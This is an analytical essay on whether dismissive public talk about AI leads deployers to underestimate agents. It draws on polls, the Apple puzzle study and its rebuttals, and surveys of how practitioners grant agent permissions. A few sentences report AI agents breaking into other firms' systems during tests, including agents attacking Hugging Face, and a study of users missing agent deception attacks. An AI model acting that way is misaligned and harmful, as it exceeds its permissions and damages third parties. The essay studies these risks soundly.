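# Does Public Skepticism About AI Lead Deployers to Underestimate Dangerous Systems?

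## The claim and the evidence it needs

Capability skepticism is the belief that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do little. People express it publicly by calling chatbots "autocomplete", their output "slop", and the industry a bubble about to burst. Dismissive framing means talk like this, which presents AI as weak, trivial or overhyped.

Some writers think that dismissing AI as weak is dangerous, because people who believe this will not prepare for what AI can do. One version of the argument concerns voters and governments. Another concerns deployers, the people and organizations that put AI systems to use, as opposed to the companies that train them. In that version, a hobbyist or a ten-person firm hears for years that AI is a toy, and so gives a system access it should never have. Small deployers like these have no safety or security specialists to correct the mistake.

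The question has become more practical as agents have spread. A chatbot mostly answers questions. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes an agent as a system that turns a user's high-level goal into a plan and acts on it, for example by running code or editing documents. Someone who underestimates an agent that holds the company's passwords could lose much more than the useful answers they might miss by underestimating a chatbot.

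### Who makes the claim

The worry predates ChatGPT. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) urged researchers to be cautious when reporting how language systems fail. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses both overclaiming and underclaiming. It gives the phrase "stochastic parrots", which portrays language models as machines that only predict the next word, as an example of underclaiming. The harm it describes, though, is that society misses out on useful tools.

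People who worry about catastrophic AI risk use the term "capability denial". They reason that warnings about catastrophe only make sense if AI is powerful, so a public that thinks AI is weak will dismiss the warnings and politicians will feel no pressure to act. Essayists writing for a wider audience prefer "AI denial" or "AI denialism". The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg used "AI denial" in late 2025 in a guest essay for VentureBeat, *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*. He complained that pundits had declared AI progress over after casual users judged a new OpenAI model by its surface flaws, and he attributed the mood to grief at the coming loss of human "cognitive supremacy".

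Rosenberg's essay gives no example of a company that misjudged its own AI system, although the headline implies one. Rosenberg describes at length the risk that lifelike AI characters will manipulate the public. The essay's figures even suggest that companies are not dismissing AI, since 85% of organizations in a Deloitte survey had raised their AI investment in 2025.

The historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, likens the left's dismissal of AI to the right's dismissal of climate change. He wants more AI expertise in government, international treaties and faster data center construction in Europe. David Futrelle wrote *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) after a summer in which AI companies' agents had broken into other firms' systems during tests, and concluded that governments should regulate aggressively. Both propose remedies for states and voters, but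 neither piece examines how dismissing AI affects the people who deploy it, so the claim about deployers needs separate evidence.

Critics also dispute whether the deniers exist. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens replied that Rosenberg names none of them and attributes the remarks about slop, bubbles and stalled progress to no one. Stevens also accused Rosenberg of switching between denialism, which rejects established facts, and denial, an ordinary human response to unpleasant news. In Stevens's view, calling critics denialists turns readers against them before those readers hear what the critics think.

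That criticism of Rosenberg is fair. It applies less to Bregman, who names the linguist Noam Chomsky, for calling these systems a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", and Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, for comparing them to parrots. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk also names a target, Jia Tolentino of *The New Yorker*, who admitted she had never used ChatGPT. But Tolentino's complaints, as Mounk quotes them, are that AI is "gross", launders bias, hallucinates and leaves people lonelier. Most of these express dislike of AI rather than doubt about its abilities. There is a similar problem with Mounk's three genres of denialism, which hold that AI is incompetent, that it is merely a stochastic parrot, and that it will have little economic effect. Only the first is directly about what AI can do. An economist could expect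 slow productivity gains and still expect an agent to be very good at breaking into a server.

### Skepticism, distrust, dislike and doubts about reliability

People disagree about who counts as an AI skeptic. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton sorted critics into those who think AI is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake and bad. Benjamin Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, replied that Newton had misdescribed both the people and their views. At least four attitudes are called AI skepticism, and they may not all influence a deployer in the same way.

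Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not a given user has seen it do so. Reliability is how consistently it does what people ask. A system can be capable but unreliable. For example, an agent might find a serious security flaw and then get a simple calendar entry wrong.

The argument depends on capability skepticism, or doubt about what AI can do. A café owner who thinks an agent can only write menus may leave it logged in to the business bank account because she doesn't think it could do anything there. But the same belief might equally lead her to give it only unimportant work, in which case no harm would result.

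Doubts about reliability more often make people careful, as when someone who expects mistakes keeps backups. Fortune (2025) described a Harvard Business Review survey in which half of organizations were piloting or exploring agents, but most were not ready to let agents make unsupervised decisions affecting money, customers or staff. Still, a deployer who has watched an agent fail at easy tasks may conclude that it could never carry out a long and damaging one.

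Distrust of AI companies is a separate kind of skepticism. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin, Richard Seymour treats the industry's extinction warnings as a way to attract investment. Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. A deployer who agrees might withhold customer records from these companies, or might dismiss their safety warnings as well as their advertising.

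Another attitude is plain opposition to AI. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Ben Green (2026) objects to hype because it concentrates power in the AI industry, and expressly not because it misdescribes the technology. Someone could share all of Green's politics and still think AI is powerful. If a boss orders a bookkeeper who hates AI to install it, her dislike may lead her to refuse to give it access to the ledgers, or to rush through the setup to be done with it.

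So nobody can read capability skepticism off a poll in which people report that they dislike or fear AI.

### The four links

For dismissive framing to end in a deployer's mistake, four things have to be true:

1. Dismissive framing is common, including in what deployers read and hear.
2. It lowers deployers' beliefs about capability.
3. Lower beliefs lead deployers to test less and take fewer precautions.
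4. The missing precautions cause harm.

Researchers could largely settle the first claim by taking a fair sample of what deployers read and counting how much of it describes AI as weak. The examples in the essays show only that such talk exists. If the sample were mostly vendors' boasts, or mostly alarm about rogue agents, the argument would fail at its first step.

The best evidence for the second link would be an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people different descriptions of the same system and then ask what they expect it to do. A natural experiment, in which a real event exposes similar people to different conditions, could also work. The link fails if the descriptions change only how much people like AI, or if the difference in their expectations disappears after a week of use. People's initial expectations also matter, because someone who overestimates AI might become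 more accurate after reading a few dismissive columns. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which participants tended to overestimate AI agents' abilities relative to their own, and continued to see AI as a single general intelligence even when shown evidence to the contrary.

The third link, that deployers who expect little of a system take fewer precautions, sounds like common sense but may be the weakest. Testing it would mean comparing deployers who run the same system but hold different beliefs about it. The link would be supported if those who expected little gave the system wider permissions and skipped trial runs, but not if they took the same precautions as everyone else, or more. Two recent studies give some reason to doubt the link. *Are You Sure?* (2026) examined how well people notice when an agent is deceiving them. Of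 its users, 97.0% trusted agents to do tasks correctly, and those who knew that a task was risky acted no more safely. In the medical task, which users rated the riskiest, they noticed 7.3% of the attacks. They were focused on getting the task done. If knowing about a danger does so little to make people careful, correcting deployers' beliefs about capability may not help much either.

In the other study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about how they handle an agent's requests for permission. Most (76.6%) looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But 33.6% had become less careful over time, and 57.0% were more willing to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Salerno and colleagues attribute the relaxed scrutiny to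 familiarity, the large number of requests and the safety of a controlled environment. They do not list disbelief in the agent's abilities as a reason, though the study did not set out to test for it, and 13 of the 18 interviewees worked at large companies. The pattern better fits the main rival explanation, overtrust, which means relying on a system, or on its built-in rules, more than its behavior warrants.

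An incident supports the fourth link if investigators can point to a missing precaution that would have prevented the harm. To support the whole argument, they must also show that the deployer left it out because the system seemed too weak to need it. Incidents involving well-informed deployers count against the idea that disbelief is the main problem. In the largest incident Futrelle describes, some 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run at OpenAI, which had not learned about AI from skeptical columnists.

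A single study could in principle test the whole claim, but nobody appears to have run it. Researchers would randomly assign some small deployers to read articles dismissive of AI, then give all the deployers an agent to set up, and record the permissions they grant, the tests they run and any damage the agent causes.

### Two ways to underestimate a system

A deployer can also underestimate a system for a reason that has nothing to do with public talk, namely never having seen it at its best. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing or further training. Most small deployers do little of it. That suggests splitting the error in two:

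total underestimate = (capability in skilled hands − capability observed) + (capability observed − capability believed)

The first bracket is the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does for skilled users and what it does for unskilled ones. The second is the belief gap, the difference between what a deployer has seen the model do and what they believe it can do. The observed capability cancels out when the two are added, so the total is what the model can do for skilled users minus what the deployer believes it can do.

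Suppose, for example, that skilled testers get a model to complete 80% of a fixed set of tasks. A small deployer tries the same tasks and sees the model complete 30%, but believes the true figure is 10% because it attributes some of the successes to luck. The deployer underestimates the model by 70 percentage points, of which 50 are the elicitation gap and 20 are the belief gap.

Dismissive framing can cause the 20 points directly, by persuading the deployer to discount what she saw. It can add to the 50 points only indirectly, by making her test less, because a newspaper column doesn't change how the model responds to her prompts. If she would otherwise have kept trying until she saw 45% (also an invented figure), then framing accounts for 15 of the 50 points. The other 35 come from lack of skill and would remain even without dismissive framing.

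The essayists' anecdotes often belong in the first bracket. Bregman describes skeptics who asked ChatGPT for a limerick in 2023, saw it do badly and closed the tab. If they believe exactly what they saw, their belief gap is zero, and their mistake was testing once, badly, on a model that is now years old. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied also built their understanding mainly from what they could observe, and 73.0% of those surveyed thought they understood their agents fully.

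The belief gap can also be negative. A deployer who has seen 30% and believes 60% is too trusting given her own experience, yet she still underestimates the model by 20 points. Because the same person can both overtrust and underestimate a model, it is hard to tell from one incident which one caused it.

Such arithmetic is valid only if all three figures refer to the same tasks. A percentage also counts every task equally, though one dangerous task may matter more than dozens of routine ones. The elicitation gap is easy to confuse with uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Uplift can be small because the model is weak, because its users are unskilled, or because they were already good at the task.

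A capability can cause harm only if it is drawn out, but people other than the deployer, or the system itself, can do that. An agent may retry a task many times with tools the deployer forgot she had connected, and an attacker may know much better prompts than she does.

### Deployers are not a sample of the public

Deployers have usually decided that an AI system is worth running, so they are unlikely to be skeptical of AI's capabilities. They are also a small group. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026.

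Skeptics do seem to be more common among those who don't use AI. In *AI in the Workplace*, Andy Kemp reported on a February 2026 Gallup study of 23,717 American employees. Where employers made AI available, 39% of non-users did not believe it could help with their work, compared with 22% of infrequent users. Gallup asked separately about ethical opposition, which was 43% among non-users and 25% among infrequent users. The pattern is similar among businesses. In *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, Maggie Smith found that about 63% of firms with no plans to use AI considered it not applicable to their operations, and about 22% cited a lack of knowledge about it.

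If people who doubt AI mostly don't deploy it, their doubts can't cause many careless deployments. Dismissive framing might prevent some accidents by keeping the least prepared people from installing agents. An effect that researchers measure in the general public could also be smaller or absent among the people who run these systems.

The objection has limits. A roofing firm that finds AI "not applicable" has said little about how powerful AI is. The skeptical 22% of Gallup's infrequent users do use AI. In a survey reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, only 44% of respondents who had deployed agents called them highly capable of automating manual tasks for security teams with limited human intervention. Some of the rest may have been judging reliability, however.

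Some businesses use AI without ever having decided to deploy it. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* cites national figures from the same Census Bureau survey showing that 17.9% of businesses used AI in a business function, while 22.6% had employees who used it for work. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that workers can use AI in firms that have not adopted it. An owner who thinks AI is useless and doesn't know her staff are using it on company accounts has no reason to write rules for it or check what it can access. She fits the argument well, but a survey that asks only whether her business has adopted AI will count her as a non-user.

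## "The Illusion of Thinking": how a limited test became a general verdict

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published a study of how AI models handle puzzles, and within days commentators were citing it as proof that AI cannot think. The first step in the argument is the claim that such dismissive framing is common. Comparing the researchers' wording with the headlines shows how some of that framing arises, though this case cannot show how common it is.

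In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Developers often support claims about such models with scores on mathematics exams, but the team distrusted those scores because a model may have seen the questions during training. On one American exam, people did better in 2025 than in 2024 while models did worse, as one would expect if the older questions had leaked into the training data.

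### The puzzles and the collapse

Puzzles get around some of this, since researchers can make them larger without changing the rules. The team used four:

- Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks between pegs.
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space.
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
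- Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks into a target pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" switched on, against their ordinary counterparts. The researchers analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, but could not run any code.

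On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium ones the reasoning models' extra working helped. On large ones both kinds failed. In Tower of Hanoi the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, though DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles before collapsing at nine. The models also wrote less working as they approached the point of failure, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Most surprisingly, they failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution method.

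Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers". Those are strong claims, but "beyond certain" and "may" limit them. The researchers also acknowledged that their puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and might not represent real-world problems.

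### Knowing the method and writing out the moves

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

There is a simple method. To move *n* disks, first move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disk to its destination, then move the *n* − 1 on top of it. To move *n* − 1 disks, do the same with *n* − 2, and so on down to a single disk. If M(*n*) is the number of moves, then

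M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1

The method is the same for three disks as for 15, and a program of a few lines can carry it out. But each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Writing out the 15-disk solution at one move per second would take a person more than nine hours, and a single slip would spoil it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and that its slips are independent of one another:

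| Disks | Minimum moves | Chance of a list with no slips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

This imaginary model is equally competent at the method in every row, so a failure to write out a long solution doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a method for solving the puzzle.

### The objections

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and argued that the collapse resulted mostly from how Apple had set up the test. Alex Lawsen credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

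One problem was the length of the answers. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a 15-disk solution would need around 328,000, five times what the models could write, and no model could have passed. Yet the models were already failing at eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models were cutting long answers short. In one replication, posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

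Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version that November. They dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but pointed out that the models usually went wrong long before the end of the list of moves, at around move 40 of 255 in the eight-disk puzzle. The Apple team has the stronger argument here, because a tendency to keep answers short would not explain such an early mistake.

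Lawsen was right about River Crossing. The original test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and the models scored zero on them. The Apple team also dropped these puzzles but stood by its finding, because the models mostly failed from three pairs up, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

The Blocks World test had a smaller flaw. The prompt called for the shortest solution, which can be far harder to find than any solution at all, but the grading accepted either.

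Lawsen then asked several models, including the Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Apple had tested, for a program that would print the 15-disk solution. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admitted to running too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they had barred tools on purpose, because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data and a model might write a correct one from memory. They compared their test to a mathematics exam that makes students integrate by hand even though software could give the answer.

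That is a reasonable defense of a test of reasoning, but a deployer needs to know what the system can do once it is running on her computer, usually with the ability to run code. It doesn't matter to her whether the system worked out the program or remembered it. A score measured without tools can therefore answer Apple's question fairly and still seriously underestimate what the system can do when she deploys it.

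### What survived the corrections

Some of the failures remained after other researchers fixed the test. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep output length from affecting the results, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting where the last answer had ended. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks up and often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

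In River Crossing, by contrast, when every puzzle had a solution, the model reliably handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat that held four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work, so a puzzle's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. The study tested one model with 10 attempts per setup, which is enough to show that Apple's River Crossing result did not generalize, but not enough to give precise success rates.

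In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer an explanation, other than a breakdown in reasoning, for why a model would fail at a procedure that someone has just described to it. They asked three models for the first *c* moves of a 10-disk Hanoi puzzle. They shuffled the disk labels so that a memorized solution would be useless, and supplied a rule that determines which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still fell as *c* grew.

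They trace this to small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. The errors build up over a long task, and the answer goes wrong when their total crosses a threshold. Two numbers describe each combination of model and task: *r*, a rate of background noise, and *q*, roughly the number of different ways in which the answer could plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, their formula simplifies to

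accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

With an invented *r* of 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. The model is equally noisy throughout, even though the drop looks like a collapse on a graph.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the tasks well, and much better than the assumption of independent slips used in the table above. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because that model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models tested, but the third, DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern.

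Apple's researchers were right that the models could not reliably carry out long procedures step by step, even with instructions, and that limits on output length did not fully explain the failures. Their critics were also right that some of the puzzles were impossible or too long, and that the same models could get the answer by writing a program. The evidence for a "fundamental barrier" is much weaker, since accumulating noise would produce the same accuracy curve.

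### From eight disks to "they aren't reasoning"

Most of this work came too late for the first headlines. On June 12, Security Magazine, which is read by people who work in security, published *Advanced AI Experiences "Complete Accuracy Collapse" When Given Complex Problems* (2025). The quoted phrase comes from the Apple paper's abstract, where the collapse happens "beyond certain complexities" on puzzles. The headline leaves out the puzzles and replaces the threshold with "complex problems" in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but a reader of the headline could easily conclude that the models fail at anything difficult.

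A commentary on the technology site 9to5Mac kept more of the detail. It correctly reported that models fail after seven or eight disks, and that supplying the method doesn't help. It then concluded, "In other words, they aren't reasoning". That doesn't follow from the findings, because by that standard a person who knows the method but loses track at move 40 isn't reasoning either. Graham Turner similarly wrote in a news report that the models "don't truly reason", but added "in their current form, anyway". Apple's researchers had written more cautiously that their results raised questions about the models' reasoning.

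Other writers compared the models with children. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, noted that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle. He called it "truly embarrassing" that the models could not reliably solve it. But a child playing with wooden disks can see where every disk is after each move, while the models had to write out the whole list of moves in text. Marcus also passed on a narrower point, the one that has held up best, from Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors. Mirzadeh said that the finding was "not just about 'solving' the puzzle" and pointed Marcus to the section on supplying the models with the method.

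These commentators mostly presented a result about reliability as a verdict on capability. The Irish Times' *Don't be fooled* (2025) strayed further from the experiment. It retold an episode of the 1960s TV series *The Prisoner* in which people absorb a university degree from a screen, called this "rote learning without the capacity for reason", and credited the Apple paper with bringing the issue to light.

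The authors share some responsibility. They chose the word "illusion" for the title. Their abstract mentions "complete accuracy collapse" but not that the models couldn't use tools, and the remark about a "narrow slice" comes near the end of the paper. The programmer Simon Willison thought the study got far more attention than it deserved because its title appealed to people who already considered language models "over-hyped junk".

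Not all the coverage was like this. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) gave "Sure, up to a point" as its answer to whether the models can reason, and mentioned the rebuttals directly under the headline. The few articles cited here were also chosen for their wording, so they can't show what most readers saw.

### Where the models stand in 2026

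Newer models get further on puzzles like these, but without tools they still fail at some size. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, graded by difficulty. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro did best on logic puzzles that involve working out which statements must be true or false to satisfy a set of conditions, passing all six levels. No model solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, and only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro solved even the easiest Sudoku.

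A sudden drop in accuracy as the Hanoi puzzle grows doesn't show whether a model fails to understand the puzzle or understands it and occasionally slips. If each move is correct with probability *p*, the chance of solving the puzzle with *n* disks is about *p* raised to the power 2^*n* − 1, which also drops suddenly. Utsho and colleagues give this formula themselves, but they take the sudden drops as a sign of brittle shortcuts because they believe genuine reasoning would get worse gradually.

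None of these six models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, and no one seems to have published a test of this kind on the ones that are. Raju and Netrapalli note that models can easily write code to solve such problems, so the limit matters less in practice than it may seem.

It is still disputed whether any of this counts as reasoning, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) called the science "far from settled". A more useful idea for a deployer is "jagged intelligence", the term researchers use for the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) demonstrates it by training a small language model to solve a sliding-tile puzzle, and stresses that AI has gained powerful abilities while still making basic blunders. Someone who has heard only about the blunders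 can't infer from them what AI is able to do.

The Apple case shows one way dismissive framing arises. Researchers gave a careful but flawed experiment a sweeping title, and writers who had little space or had already made up their minds left out the experiment's conditions. Nobody has shown that a deployer acted on the resulting headlines.

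## What Americans believe AI can do

American opinion polls mostly show worry about AI, which is different from doubt about what it can do. If dismissive coverage had persuaded most people that AI is weak, polls ought to show that doubt. Pollsters ask about capability less often, and when they do, the answers vary a lot from task to task.

### Worry about AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% felt more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac University survey in September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)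 reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll in the fall of 2026 thought AI was developing "too fast". Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, described by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) in *Americans and AI 2026*, about two-thirds said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

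This doesn't look like a public that thinks AI is a toy. Nor does the worry come only from people who have never tried it. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI development, rising to 78% among the most frequent users. (The proposal came with a reason attached, that each new model could get a more careful evaluation, which probably won it some support.)

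Still, people can worry about AI without thinking that today's systems are powerful. Quinnipiac asked about future systems, so someone could answer "very concerned" even if she considers the assistant on her laptop harmless. Other worries could apply even to a mediocre chatbot. When Pew asked people in 2025 why they rated AI's risks to society as high, the most common answer was that it weakens human skills and connections.

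The word "skeptical" adds to the confusion. Gottfried and colleagues call Americans "deeply skeptical of AI", but their evidence is that people expect AI to have bad effects, move too fast and make personal data less secure. Between March 31 and April 2, the polling firm YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%), while 38% chose "skeptical". Some of that 38% may doubt that AI works, and others may doubt that it will do any good.

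### Whether people think AI is overhyped

Pew surveyed 5,023 adults from June 9 to 15, 2025 (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). It asked them whether AI had been made out to be a bigger deal than it really is, a smaller deal, or about right. Pew Research Center's *Views of AI's impact on society and human abilities* reports that 36% said AI had been made out to be a smaller deal than it is, 21% said a bigger deal and 36% said about right.

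By this measure, about one American in five thought AI was overhyped, while 36% thought the reverse. The second group may well have heard people play AI down, but if so, they weren't persuaded.

This measure is rough because "a big deal" can refer to AI's effects on schools or jobs as easily as to its abilities, and someone who wants more attention paid to AI's dangers would also answer "smaller deal". Pew was also interviewing people in the same week that the headlines about Apple's puzzle study came out, so its figures can't reflect most of what people have read about AI since.

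Americans' views on AI investment and jobs give mixed evidence about how capable they think AI is. In an Economist/YouGov poll of February 13–16, 2026, 54% thought companies were investing too much in AI and 4% too little. Those who said too much may believe AI is a bubble, but they might also think it works and dislike it. In the same poll, 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) put the figure at 79% over the next ten years. Most people who expect AI to take jobs presumably think it can do some of the work, although a few may expect employers to fire staff because they believe exaggerated sales claims.

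### Ratings on particular tasks

Americans rate AI lowest when pollsters ask them to compare it with humans at a specific job. In May 2023, Gallup and Bentley University asked 5,458 adults to make that comparison for nine tasks. About two-thirds said AI was worse than people at driving, giving medical advice and recommending whom to hire (Bentley-Gallup, 2023). But 68% thought it was at least as good as people at customizing what people see online, 65% at recommending products and 60% at helping students with coursework.

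Gallup repeated the questions with 3,270 adults from May 4 to 11, 2026. The share saying AI was worse than humans had fallen by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but had barely changed for hiring. Most of those who changed their minds now rated AI as about equal to people. The share calling AI better than humans rose only for homework help, and only slightly, from 26% to 29%.

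Gallup concludes that Americans still believe AI performs worse than people on every task it asked about in both years. A majority can't have said "worse" every time, since 60% were content with AI's help with coursework in 2023. Gallup presumably means that "worse" was a more common answer than "better". For driving and medical advice, though, a fall of five to seven points from about two-thirds would leave roughly 60% still saying "worse".

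YouGov asked about a different list of ten tasks, and how capable AI is "now" compared with people who do them professionally. Adding together "much" and "somewhat" gives these results:

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% |
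| Creating visual art | 20% | 24% | 42% | 14% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% |
| Writing news articles | 17% | 21% | 46% | 14% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% |
| Providing customer service | 15% | 22% | 50% | 12% |
| Writing TV scripts | 14% | 19% | 48% | 18% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% |

The software row is the most relevant here, because an agent would do most kinds of damage by writing and running code. Just over half of respondents thought AI was at least as good as professional programmers, and 27% thought it was worse. Even someone who rates AI as somewhat worse than a professional still thinks it can program, which most people can't.

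The low ratings for therapy and customer service may partly reflect what people want from AI. Someone who finds the idea of AI therapy unpleasant may readily say that AI is worse at it.

In another poll, YouGov found that 33% of respondents said AI can currently think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Respondents ranked AI narrowly ahead of the average college professor and the average programmer, and far ahead of the average toddler.

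YouGov's questions are the most direct of these, but its methods are weaker than Pew's or Gallup's because it surveys people who sign up to answer for pay. Roser excluded polls of this type because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew asked randomly recruited people the same question and found 3%. An error of that size would change most rows of the table.

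To tell whether people who give AI low ratings are underestimating it, we need something to compare those ratings with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* offers a rough comparison. It reports forecasts of when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median "superforecaster" (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

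That is probably the best evidence in these polls that ordinary people expect less of AI than specialists do. A deployer who shared the public's view would think that agents are another decade away from reliably doing a day's programming on their own. But an 80% success rate is a demanding standard, and an agent that succeeds one time in three may still succeed at something its owner didn't want it to do.

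### How people think a chatbot works

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalyzed the full published data from a poll of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. Asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, about 45% of respondents thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person was writing each answer. Only 28% chose the most accurate option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the most accurate option and 44% choosing the database.

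Only 28% chose the answer about guessing the next word, which is slight evidence against the idea that the public has absorbed dismissive slogans like "autocomplete" and "stochastic parrot". If it had, one would expect a higher share.

Thinking of AI as a database could still mislead someone who runs an agent, though this is an inference, since the poll didn't ask about agents. Unlike a database, which returns what somebody put into it, an agent can try another route when the first one fails, or write a command that nobody thought of. A shop owner who thinks of her agent as a lookup tool might give it the password to her stock records so that it can check prices, without checking what else the password opens. She would see no need for a backup, because looking something up doesn't delete it. She could make the same mistake if she thought of the agent as a script, because a script does only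 what its author wrote.

The same owner might also believe too much of what the agent tells her. Mishra argues that people who think AI retrieves verified facts will trust answers that it has made up, and in the Searchlight data only 51% understood that AI can make things up. Thinking that AI only retrieves facts could therefore lead a person both to overtrust an agent's answers and to underestimate its actions.

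This may not happen often. Anyone who watches an agent edit files for an afternoon will probably stop thinking of it as a database. Some of the 45% may also have been describing something they had seen. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and those summaries do depend on looking things up.

### How the answers fit together

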